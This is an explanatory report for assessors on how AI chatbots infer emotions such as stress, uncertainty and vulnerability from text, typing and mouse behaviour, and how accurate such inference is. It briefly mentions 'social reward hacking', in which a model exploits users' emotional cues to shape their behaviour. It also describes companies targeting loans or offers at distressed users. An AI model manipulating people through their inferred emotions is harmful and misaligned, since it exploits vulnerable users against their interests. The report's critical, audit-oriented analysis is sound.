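# Emotion inference from text and behaviour in AI systems: accuracy, supportive use and commercial manipulation

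## What emotion inference is and why its use matters

Emotion inference means estimating a person's emotional state from indirect signals, such as words or typing, instead of asking them. Researchers have worked on it since the 1990s, and chatbots now do some of it whenever a user writes about a personal problem. Suppose someone tells a chatbot at 1:40 in the morning that rent is due on Friday and they cannot sleep. A system can use that message to produce an inferred state, which is a label or score such as "anxious about money, 0.8". The 0.8 might be the strength of the anxiety or the system's confidence in the label, and a product's documentation should make clear which. The label may also be wrong. A neighbour's party might be keeping the user awake, and they might have mentioned the rent only because a reminder had just appeared on their phone.

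The company chooses what the label triggers. The chatbot could drop its jokes, slow down, and offer to draft a message to the landlord or look for local rent assistance. The company could keep advertisements out of the conversation, which is known as ad suppression. Or it could promote a personal loan, reasoning that someone worrying about Friday's rent in the middle of the night is more likely than most to accept one. Promoting the loan is commercial targeting, which means using information about a person to decide which offer, message, price or moment will earn the most. All three uses rely on the same inference, so making it more accurate improves the loan promotion as much as the help.

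### Feelings, expressions and labels

The word "anxious" in that label could refer to felt emotion, which is what a person experiences, or expressed emotion, which is what the person's words or behaviour convey to others. Someone who writes "lol rent's due again, who needs sleep" expresses amusement and may feel dread. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes what a speaker feels, what the speaker is trying to convey and what a reader perceives. Mohammad warns that buyers often want to detect one of these and wrongly assume that an off-the-shelf system does so. Many systems measure only how emotional the language is, regardless of whose emotion it is. If the tenant pastes in a furious letter from the landlord and asks for a polite reply, such a system could label the tenant "angry".

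Developers need examples labelled with emotions to train or test a system. A self-report label records what a person says they felt, while an observer label records what another person or a model judges that they felt. If the tenant ticks "worried" on a form, that is a self-report label. If three paid annotators read the message a week later and two of them choose "worried", that is an observer label, and the majority vote usually discards the third annotator's reading. Observer labels are the most common kind in language research, according to Mohammad, so a system that learns from them learns to reproduce what readers perceive. Self-reports come closer to the feeling but have their own bias, since a person who adds an emotion word as a hashtag to a public post is addressing an audience.

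Mohammad concludes that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, though they can sometimes infer a small part of it well enough to be useful. This is a reviewer's judgement, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the source of emotion labels, since only the person feeling an emotion has direct access to it.

AI systems can also infer emotion from behavioural signals, which are traces of how a person uses a device, such as typing rhythm, corrections, mouse movement, pauses and time of day. In the rent example, these would include the hour and perhaps two drafts that the user typed and deleted before sending the third. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer et al., 2024) describes two main ways to profile emotion. One uses biometrics, such as facial expressions, voice or heart activity. The other draws psychological inferences from text, images and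 people's behaviour on online platforms. A text chatbot relies on the second method, which needs no camera or wearable sensor, so the user sees little sign of it.

### Stress, excitement, uncertainty and vulnerability

Psychologists often describe emotional states with two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which some papers call activation, runs from calm to activated. Together they form the circumplex model, which James Russell published in 1980. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* sets out a version of the model in which excitement is pleasant and activated, relaxation is pleasant and calm, sadness and fatigue are unpleasant and calm, and stress, fear and anger are unpleasant and activated. *The Confrustion Constellation*, a study of confusion and frustration, also places anxiety among the unpleasant, activated emotions, and notes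 that the model has no sharp borders between emotions.

Two numbers therefore cannot distinguish an anxious tenant from an angry one, although the two might want different replies. It is also unclear where to place someone who is exhausted but wide awake with worry. The scales cannot record the words "about money", which identify what the feeling is about and may be the more valuable half of the label for a company choosing which product to promote.

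The term "positive affect" can also mislead. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes a later version of the model that rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that "positive affect" runs from excited down to sluggish and "negative affect" from distressed down to relaxed. If v is valence and a is arousal, each centred on zero, then positive affect is roughly (v + a)/√2 and negative affect is roughly (a − v)/√2. A contented, drowsy person with v = 0.7 and a = −0.7 therefore scores zero on positive affect. An assessor who sees a "positive affect" score in a vendor's documents should find out which version the vendor means.

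Uncertainty is largely a state of knowledge. The tenant does not know whether the landlord will wait another week, or whether a loan would make things better or worse. Uncertainty often feels bad, but not always. Anderson, Carleton and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, explain its usual link with bad feelings by people's tendency to imagine bad outcomes when they do not know what will happen. In a survey of 231 people, Morriss, Tupitsa and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Makes Me Emotional*, found that uncertainty went mostly with fear and anxiety, but also affected excitement and interest, depending on whether people expected something good or bad. Detecting hesitation therefore gives a system little information about how the person feels.

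Vulnerability is a lasting or passing condition that makes a person easier to harm or influence, such as grief, debt, loneliness or youth. Calling someone vulnerable is a judgement about their circumstances more than their emotions. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) lists grief and loneliness as vulnerable situations, but also coercion, housing instability, urgent legal jeopardy and serious financial hardship. A tenant who has missed three rent payments may write in a flat, practical tone, while a well-paid tenant may panic over a bank transfer that will clear by morning. A system that detects only distress would flag the well-paid tenant and miss the one in arrears, who has far more to lose from an expensive loan.

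### From affective computing to chatbots

The modern field dates from a 1995 paper and a 1997 book by Rosalind Picard of MIT, both titled *Affective Computing*. Picard described the goal as "giving emotional abilities to computers". Researchers in that tradition worked with faces, voices and body sensors as well as language. Others focused on written opinion, in work known as sentiment analysis. In 2002 Peter Turney, and separately Bo Pang, Lillian Lee and Shivakumar Vaithyanathan, published methods for sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The simplest sentiment programs add up word scores from a list, where "awful" scores below zero and "lovely" above it. These programs detect almost no emotion in "rent is due Friday and I can't sleep". Later systems learned from labelled examples and handled such sentences better, but somebody still had to choose the emotions, collect the labels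 and build the detector. General language models removed the need for this work. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, in which people answer a worried message differently from a cheerful one, so their replies can change with the user's tone even if nobody has built an emotion detector. Developers can also prompt the same model to produce an explicit label.

It is less clear how much the tone alone matters. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) starts from the premise that a user's emotional tone shapes a model's output even when the user never states the emotion. Its experiments placed short first-person statements of happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger before benchmark questions. On average, accuracy changed only slightly, and the direction varied with the task, the model and the emotion. Tone has more room to affect a reply to a sleepless tenant than an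 answer to a benchmark question, because the reply has no single right answer and can vary in warmth, length and choice of suggestions. For an auditor, this means that the lack of an "emotion" field in a database does not show that no inference took place.

*We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands* (Pillay, 2026) cites data from 70 countries in which two-thirds of regular AI users turned to a chatbot at least once a month for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters. ChatGPT alone reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Errors also matter more in a conversation than in the survey-like studies where emotion analysis works best. Mohammad points out that a system making predictions about one person often has little relevant information about them and falls back on patterns from groups. Picard told Pillay she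 was "really troubled" that companies were not using the technology to help people flourish, its original purpose.

### How chatbots earn money

Language models are expensive to train and run, and their use is growing faster than the revenue they bring in. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) gives this as the reason advertising and product placement have become attractive to AI companies. Each of these revenue sources gives a company a different reason to take an interest in a user's emotional state.

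A flat subscription brings in the same amount however long the user chats, and longer chats cost the company more in computing. The company loses this revenue when users cancel, so it has reason to look for signs of frustration or fading interest. It can respond by improving the service, offering a discount, or playing on the user's attachment to the chatbot. It also has reason to notice when a free user badly wants to continue, since that is a good moment to offer a paid plan.

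Advertisers pay for views, clicks or purchases. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* describes building systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". Anyone who optimises for outcomes wants to predict when a person will be receptive, and an inferred emotional state is one possible predictor. This gives OpenAI a motive to use emotion inference, but it is not evidence that OpenAI does so. Advertising also creates a motive for restraint, because an advertisement beside an account of hardship can drive away the user and embarrass the advertiser. OpenAI excludes conversations about serious financial hardship from advertising, but allows approved US advertisers to promote personal loans elsewhere in ChatGPT.

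With commissions and transaction fees, the company earns only if the user agrees to the transaction. These will matter more as chatbots become shopping agents that find and buy products. A lending app shows how such income can depend on urgency. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sued Cleo AI, whose app offers small cash advances. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), subscribers paid $5.99 or $14.99 a month, plus $3.99 to $9.99 if they wanted the money that day or the next. The fee for speed had at times made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue. "I need my money right now to pay my rent," one customer wrote. The agency accused Cleo of deceptive advertising and of making it hard to cancel, but did not allege any emotion inference. The FTC announced that Cleo had agreed to pay $17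 million to settle. Still, a company with that pricing earns more from customers who cannot wait, so it would profit from a reliable way to detect desperation.

Time spent raises revenue indirectly, because longer conversations have room for more advertisements and people who return every day are more likely to renew. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why the company keeps advertising out of its chatbot Claude, gives an example close to the rent case, in which a user mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on advertising would also consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic argues that even advertisements that don't affect the answers reward a company for keeping people talking, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The argument is sound as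 far as it goes, but Anthropic competes with chatbots that carry advertising, and its own revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts, which have the cancellation problem described above. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the public commitment that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." To check this, an outsider would need to see which measures the product teams actually work towards.

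### The questions an assessor asks

Mohammad recommends that anyone planning to build a system first ask why they want to automate the task at all, who will and won't benefit, and whether the work will shift power from people with a lot of it to people with less. For a product that is already running, the questions below go in order because each answer shapes the next. The later questions still matter after a bad result on the second, since a loan offer can still hurt someone the system has misread.

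1. What does the system infer about the tenant, from which signals, and does anyone store the result?
2. Is the inference right, and does "right" mean agreement with the tenant's own report or with an observer's judgement?
3. Where does the inferred state go: into the wording of the reply, into a filter that withholds advertisements, or into the choice of offer, price and moment?
4. Does using it change what people do, compared with what they would have done anyway?
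5. Is the use support, ordinary persuasion, or emotional manipulation, which exploits a person's state instead of giving reasons to weigh (though scholars dispute the exact definition)?
6. Does the law permit it where the tenant lives?
7. Which controls would catch a failure, and who outside the product team can check that they work?

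## How a system infers a state from words and behaviour

A chat company can build emotion inference in several ways, each of which leaves different evidence for an assessor, but most text systems involve the same steps. Someone chooses the labels, collects examples of each, picks a method for labelling new messages, combines the results over a conversation, and sets the score that triggers an action in the product. Systems that use typing or mouse movement have a separate pipeline that starts from timestamps instead of words.

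### Labels and examples

Many systems use the six "basic" emotions of the psychologist Paul Ekman (joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust) plus a neutral category. Under this scheme, a tenant who can't sleep is labelled afraid and a shopper who can't wait for a parcel is labelled joyful, because the list has no closer category. GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that Google researchers published in 2020, has 27 emotions plus neutral, with separate labels for nervousness and fear, for excitement and joy, and for confusion. With longer lists, annotators find similar emotions harder to tell apart, and rare emotions have few examples. Other systems replace the list with scores for valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is), but these scores don't separate anxiety from anger well, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

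Other lists of emotions were made for a particular field. *Extracting Consumer Insight from Text* (Ludwig, Danaher and colleagues, 2026) describes the Linguistic eXtractor, a market research model that detects 16 emotions from a 1997 scale of consumption emotions. The 16 include worry, excitement, envy and discontent, but not confusion.

Developers need labelled texts to train or test a system. Ludwig and colleagues surveyed 2,523 people in four English-speaking countries about a product or service they had used in the past month. Each person wrote at least 15 words about the emotions they had felt, then saw the text again beside the 16 emotions and ticked the ones that applied. The labels are self-reported, but because the survey told people to describe their emotions, the texts are probably much more open about feelings than a message like "rent is due Friday and I can't sleep".

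Another language model can supply labels more cheaply. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, had the model Qwen3-32B sort 300,000 Reddit comments into Ekman's six emotions or neutral. It labelled too many neutral, so they also had it rewrite some of those to express a chosen emotion and write about 60,000 new posts. The final dataset has about 400,000 texts. The labels record the category the model chose, not what a writer felt or a human reader perceived.

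### Prompting a general model

The quickest method is to prompt a general language model for the label. Zhang and Zhong request a JSON object, a structured record that other software can read, with fields for whether the text is in English, whether it expresses emotion, and which emotion. The developer doesn't have to train a model and can change the labels in a minute.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 prompted classifiers, called EmoClassifiers, and used them on real conversations. Each prompts a language model with one question, such as "Is the user actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant?", to be answered yes, no or unsure. The prompt includes earlier messages as context but marks the one to judge. It also tells the model to disregard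 the content of any story the user wants help writing, so that a character's anger isn't mistaken for the user's.

The classifiers run in two tiers to reduce computation. Five broad ones check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 check for specific behaviour by the user or the chatbot, such as sharing problems or using pet names. They run only if a related broad classifier has returned "yes". Otherwise the system records "no" for them, so a wrong "no" in the first tier can cause wrong ones in the second.

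Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any person reading them. The study kept the category labels but not the conversations, and linked the labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. This shows that a company can assemble an emotional history of each user from labels alone. The study was for research into well-being, and Phang and colleagues regard the results as descriptive statistics, not precise descriptions of individual interactions. A product that acted on one user's label would therefore need more precision than they claim for the method.

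### Fine-tuning a classifier

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer takes a trained language model, shows it labelled examples, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The Linguistic eXtractor starts from Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For each text, the training prompt names an emotion such as joy, and the correct answer is "joy present" or "joy not present", depending on what the consumer ticked. Training lowers a quantity called the loss:

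L = −Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, q)

Here x is the consumer's text, q is the prompt, and yᵢ is the i-th token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct answer. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

Adjusting all 3 billion weights would take a lot of computing power, so Ludwig and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, so that the model uses W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. In the Linguistic eXtractor, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, training therefore adjusts 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

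Rare emotions make training harder. In the survey, 939 people reported joy and only 39 reported loneliness, so a model that never detected loneliness would be right more than 98% of the time. The developers therefore matched the 39 lonely texts with 39 others, which forces the model to learn the difference. But because half of the training texts come from lonely customers, the model may detect loneliness too often in ordinary ones.

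On most of the 16 emotions, the fine-tuned model matched consumers' own reports at least as well as larger general models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old. Ludwig and colleagues then tuned it further on Amazon and Yelp reviews that human coders had labelled. An assessor whose vendor uses the Linguistic eXtractor should find out which data trained the version in use, because the survey version reproduces self-reports, while the review version also reflects observers' judgements. Ludwig and colleagues offer the tool as a free web application that accepts a spreadsheet of customer texts, so a company can start labelling emotions without machine-learning staff.

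### Reading a model's activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates before the model predicts the next token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from these activations. In the simplest version, each label gets a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and training finds the weights w and offset b that best separate the labelled examples. Training the probe does not change the language model.

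Zhang and Zhong attached two-layer probes to models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. They read the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text. At the input, before any layer had combined the words, the probes did no better than chance. The emotional signal appeared in the early layers and was strongest partway through the network. The probes were also more accurate than the same model when prompted, by a wide margin in the smallest model and by about two percentage points in one with 8 billion weights. A small model's activations can therefore hold information about emotion that its written answers don't show.

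Probes add little computation because they reuse numbers that the chatbot computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals to use probes to detect misuse instead of a second language model, which would have to process the full text. A company could use the same method to detect emotion.

Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, trained probes to sort users into three levels of distress: none, mild, and moderate or above. They cut Reddit posts into fragments, an average of about seven per post, and sent them one at a time to two open models, roughly as people reveal a problem in a chat. After each fragment, the probe gave a new estimate. The probe reads the chatbot's own representation of the user's distress, whereas a separate classifier would have measured only the user's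 text, and asking the chatbot for an estimate would have altered the conversation. However, the labels used to train the probe came from another language model.

Averaging can also produce a probe. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them. This gives each emotion, such as "desperate", a direction in the space of activations. A new message scores high for an emotion if its activations point the same way. In one test message, which resembles the rent example, a user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. The message activated the "desperate" direction even though it names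 no emotion.

Such a direction is easy to misread because it can reflect the danger of a situation rather than the user's emotion. In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. A product that treated this activation as the user's own emotion would record terror in someone who expressed relief.

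### From messages to a decision

A single message is thin evidence, so many systems combine several. The simplest rule labels the whole conversation if any message triggers the classifier. Phang and colleagues point out that this produces more false positives in long conversations. If each message has a probability p of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, then N messages produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.02, that is 18% for 10 messages and 64% for 50. Their correction is to calculate the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one of the m that triggered the classifier:

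1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. If one of a conversation's 50 messages triggers the classifier and K is 10, the conversation's score drops from 1 to 0.2.

A developer can also take a running average that gives recent messages more weight, or have the model reprocess the whole conversation at every turn, as Star and colleagues did. Stored memory adds evidence from earlier chats. A note that the tenant missed a payment in March may help a chatbot interpret tonight's message, or it may be out of date. Phang and colleagues suggest that memory could provide useful context for emotional support, but could also contribute to "social reward hacking", in which a model exploits emotional cues to shape a user's behaviour or preferences for its own goals.

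The company then needs a threshold for acting. Suppose that p is the probability that the tenant is anxious, F is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M is the cost of missing a real case. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a company thinks that showing an advertisement to an anxious person is nine times as bad as withholding one needlessly, it should withhold advertisements at any score above 0.1. If it thinks an unwanted message about debt advice is four times as bad as a missed one, it should send the message only at a score above 0.8. This calculation doesn't settle whose interests count, and a lender could base it on its own profit. It also requires a score that behaves like a probability, which may not be true of a language model's stated confidence or the output of a classifier trained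 on artificially balanced examples.

### Typing, mouse movement and timing

Behavioural inference starts with a log of events. For typing, the basic measures are dwell time, which is how long a key stays down, and flight time, which is the time between releasing one key and pressing the next. In a sample log in *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (Amin and Di Iorio, 2025), someone holds A for 93 milliseconds, presses M 203 milliseconds after releasing A, and holds M for 125 milliseconds. Fast typists often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the flight time negative. Amin and Di Iorio delete negative values when they clean the data, which removes part of a fast typist's rhythm. They aim to recognise people by how they type, so a log used to infer emotion may also identify the person.

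A company gets these events only if its app or web page records them on the user's device. The time each message reaches the server is enough to work out the hour and roughly how long the user took to reply after the chatbot finished its last answer. The tenant's two deleted drafts do not appear in the conversation, so an assessor has to inspect what the app sends to find out whether the company captures them.

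Software then turns the events into features, which are summary numbers for a window of time that can be as long as a day. For *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, a study of depression and mania, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) gave 128 people a smartphone keyboard that recorded the time and type of each keypress but never the content. They divided each day's backspaces by that day's keypresses, and the average rate was 0.161, or about one press in six. A daily rate may suit symptoms that last for weeks, but it cannot show that someone became upset at a particular moment.

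In *Show me how you use your mouse*, Freihaut and Göritz (2024) recorded the cursor's position 50 times a second for five minutes every hour over two weeks, and asked 179 participants to rate their valence and arousal. The researchers used pauses to divide the recordings into separate movements. There was no agreed standard for how long a pause ends a movement, so they tried one, two and three seconds, and calculated 31 features of timing and path for each version. Developers can also combine data from different devices, as *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* did with mouse and keyboard features in a simulated office.

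The usual explanation for why emotion might affect typing and mouse movement has two parts. The first is cognitive load. Worry occupies attention and working memory, which people also need to plan and correct their movements, so a worried person might hesitate, mistype or take a crooked path to a button. The second is motor control, since emotion can affect muscle activity and the nerve pathways that drive it. Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress*, expected stress to change the balance between speed and accuracy. *Tracking stress via the computer mouse* describes an experiment that used mouse movements to look for muscle stiffness. Liu, Ning and colleagues suggest that the link between emotion and backspaces reflects rumination, which means repeatedly going over the same thoughts, and difficulty with planning and correcting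 errors.

These mechanisms are plausible, but each signal has many other causes. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion* (2026) notes that switching keyboards or being tired makes it harder even to recognise someone by their typing. A long reply delay might mean that the tenant is crying or has gone to make tea. Freihaut and Göritz say that little theory directly connects emotion with mouse use, and they found at best a weak and sporadic relationship in everyday life.

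### One model for everybody, or a personal baseline

People type very differently, so a model with the same cut-offs for everyone could repeatedly label a clumsy typist as stressed. The usual remedy is to compare each person with their own past, using z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the current value and μ and σ are that person's average and standard deviation. If the tenant's backspace rate is usually 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a rate of 0.24 tonight gives z = 1.6. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026) standardised their features this way and then trained shared models for all participants.

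A shared model still assumes that stress changes everyone's behaviour in the same direction. Freihaut and Göritz also tested models without that assumption. In simplified notation, the rating of person i at moment j is

Aᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + β₁x̄ᵢ + (β₂ + bᵢ)(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + error

where xᵢⱼ is a mouse feature such as speed and x̄ᵢ is that person's average. The term uᵢ is the person's usual mood, and bᵢ lets the effect of a change in speed differ between people. One person's mouse may speed up with arousal while another's slows down.

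Personal models need a history, so they do not work for new users, and the company has to keep behavioural records on everyone else. They can also miss lasting worry. If the tenant has been in arrears since the company began measuring, months of worry become the baseline and tonight's behaviour looks normal. Personal models can also seem more accurate than they are. Between 56% and 64% of the variation in Freihaut and Göritz's ratings came from stable differences between people, so a model that learned only each person's usual mood would appear to predict well without detecting any change in mood.

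### How the four states become labels

**Stress.** Liu, Chiossi and colleagues gave 29 people quiz questions, some with a 15-second countdown. They labelled stress both by whether the timer was running and by the participant's own rating after each question, from 1 (extremely relaxed) to 7 (extremely stressed). Someone who enjoys racing a clock would be labelled stressed by the first method and relaxed by the second. The researchers left out neutral ratings of 4 when training on self-reports, so those models had no category for a person who was neither stressed nor relaxed. Both labels describe a few seconds of pressure over a quiz question, which is very different from a week of worry about rent.

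In the Linguistic eXtractor, excitement is a feeling that consumers remembered having about a purchase and either ticked or didn't, with no record of how strong it was. Freihaut and Göritz labelled the ends of their arousal scale "calm" and "excited", so a frightened participant would have had to move the slider towards "excited". A vendor's excitement score could therefore mean eager anticipation or any kind of agitation, and a shop using the score could mistake alarm for enthusiasm.

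**Uncertainty** often has no text label of its own, so developers look for signs of hesitation. Liu, Chiossi and colleagues counted how often the cursor stayed still for more than half a second and how often it reversed direction vertically, and measured how far it travelled. They treat these measures as proxies for indecision, effortful processing and engagement with the task, which are different states. The cursor may also be still because the person is reading. Even a perfect measure of indecision about which button to click would not show whether the tenant knows how the landlord will react.

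The **vulnerability** label departs furthest from the concept it is named after. The EmoClassifiers definition covers "openness about struggles or sensitive emotions", so the label records what a user discloses. A user who writes freely about a bad day at work can meet this definition, while a tenant who is behind on rent and writes in a flat tone may not. An advertising filter that relied on such a label would protect users according to how openly they write.

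### The rent example as a score

Suppose a company wants a confidence score for the label "anxious about money". The numbers here are illustrative. At 1:37 the tenant asks how many days late rent can be, and a prompted classifier returns 0.40. At 1:40 the tenant writes about Friday's rent and not being able to sleep, and the classifier returns 0.80. A running average that gives three-quarters of the weight to the latest message is then 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.70.

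The system then adds the behavioural evidence. It converts the text score, p, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because contributions on that scale can be added, and then converts the total back to a probability.

| Evidence | Value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Text of both messages | 0.70 | +0.85 |
| Backspace rate | 1.6 standard deviations above the tenant's usual rate | +0.32 |
| Time of day | 1:40 a.m. | +0.20 |
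| Total | 0.80 | 1.37 |

The weights, here 0.2 for each standard deviation of the backspace rate and 0.2 for the late hour, would normally come from training data. Bad weights can cause the same fact to be counted twice. The tenant has already written that they can't sleep, so the late hour adds little new information but still raises the score. The score would be the same if a neighbour's party were keeping the tenant awake.

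With the thresholds worked out earlier, even the first message is enough for the chatbot to withhold advertisements. It does not send the debt-advice message, because the score before rounding is 0.797, just below 0.8. If memory holds the note about the missed payment in March and that note adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the score rises to 0.87 and the chatbot sends the message, even though the tenant's words and typing are the same.

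### Inference with and without a record

In that example the company stores an explicit inference, "anxious about money, 0.80", in a field of a record. An auditor can ask for the database design, count how often the label appears, and trace which programs read it.

An implicit inference shapes the reply without producing a label. Star and colleagues observed something like this in both of their models, which spent fewer replies teaching facts or skills as a probe's estimate of distress rose. The models had not been told to estimate distress, and the probe's output never entered the conversation. This pattern does not prove that the models' representation of distress caused the change, because distressing messages also differ from calm ones in subject, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Sofroniew and colleagues have related causal evidence. Artificially strengthening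 emotion directions inside Claude changed its stated preferences and behaviour, but their experiments did not examine how Claude adapts its help to a user's mood.

An auditor with full access to a model may still find no stored record of a speaker's emotional state. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting representation of that state in Claude's activations and did not find convincing evidence of one. Claude seems to recover the emotion from the earlier text when it matters for the next words. The auditor would therefore have to choose a point in the conversation, a layer and a probe, and each choice could affect the result.

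Outsiders can rarely probe a closed chatbot, because a probe needs the model's activations and the makers do not normally share them. Star and colleagues had to use open models for this reason. An auditor of a closed product can instead send pairs of conversations that make the same request in different moods and compare the replies. Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar pair to compare activations inside a model. A user planning an anniversary party says that the marriage has lately been either "really hard" or "really good", with every other word identical. Just before the reply began, the "happy" direction was much more active in the "really good" version.

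Some products fall between explicit and implicit inference. A chatbot with memory might save the sentence "user is anxious about paying rent" among notes about diet and holidays. The company then has a record of a named customer's inferred emotional state, but an auditor who searches the database for an emotion field will not find it.

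## Testing whether the inference is right

An accuracy figure for emotion inference measures how well the system's labels agree with a reference set, called the ground truth. The choice of ground truth can change the figure more than the choice of model, because annotators can agree on a label that the writer would reject. An assessor therefore needs to know who supplied the ground truth before looking at the score.

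### Whose answer counts as correct

Observers often disagree with each other. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual votes behind GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and for 6.3% no two annotators shared a label. A majority vote hides these disagreements, so a model that reproduces it looks accurate even on comments that divided the annotators.

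Observers can also miss what the person reports. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared speakers' ratings of their own emotions with observers' ratings in two collections of recorded speech. In MuSE, speakers talked for about two minutes and then rated their own valence and arousal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, observers agreed with the speakers at 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for arousal. In IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, agreement was 0.78 and 0.56. El-Tawil and colleagues think the likely reason for the difference is timing, because the IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves later, while watching their own recordings. Watching a recording makes the speaker partly an observer too. A vendor that advertises testing against self-reports could mean either kind of self-rating.

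Freihaut and Göritz point out that self-reports also rely on self-awareness and judgement, and that people may skip a questionnaire when they are in certain moods, which removes those moments from the data. Self-reports are still the better test when a company claims its product can tell how users feel. Observer labels are good enough if the company only claims that the product finds messages a human moderator would consider distressed.

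### What the scores measure

Suppose 100 users each send a message and then report whether they are anxious. Twenty say yes. The system flags 25 messages, and 10 of those come from anxious users.

| | User reports anxiety | User reports no anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the message | 10 | 15 |
| System does not flag it | 10 | 65 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 10/25 or 40%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of anxious users whom the system finds, 10/20 or 50%. Specificity is the share of the other users whom it correctly leaves alone, 65/80 or 81%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

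F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.44

Plain accuracy is higher, at 75%, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how common the state is. Flagging all 100 messages would give an F1 of 0.33 here, but 0.67 if half the users were anxious. When a system has several categories, macro F1 averages their F1 scores, so grief counts as much as joy even if grief is much rarer.

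Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.75. The system flags 25% of messages and 20% of users are anxious, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

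For ratings on a scale, El-Tawil and colleagues use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2sₓᵧ / (sₓ² + sᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is twice the covariance of the two sets of ratings, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their averages. If five people rate how pleasant they feel as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and the system gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the ordinary correlation is 1 because the system has the order and spacing right. The CCC is 4/(2 + 2 + 4) = 0.5, because the system rates each person two points higher than they rate themselves.

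### Text compared with the writer's own account

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload their own recent posts, 729 in all, and tick every one of the 28 GoEmotions categories that each post expressed. Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

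| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People demographically similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People demographically different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models beat the people because they found more of the emotions that writers had ticked. The models' labels were no more likely to be right than those of similar people, and on average about six in ten were wrong. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

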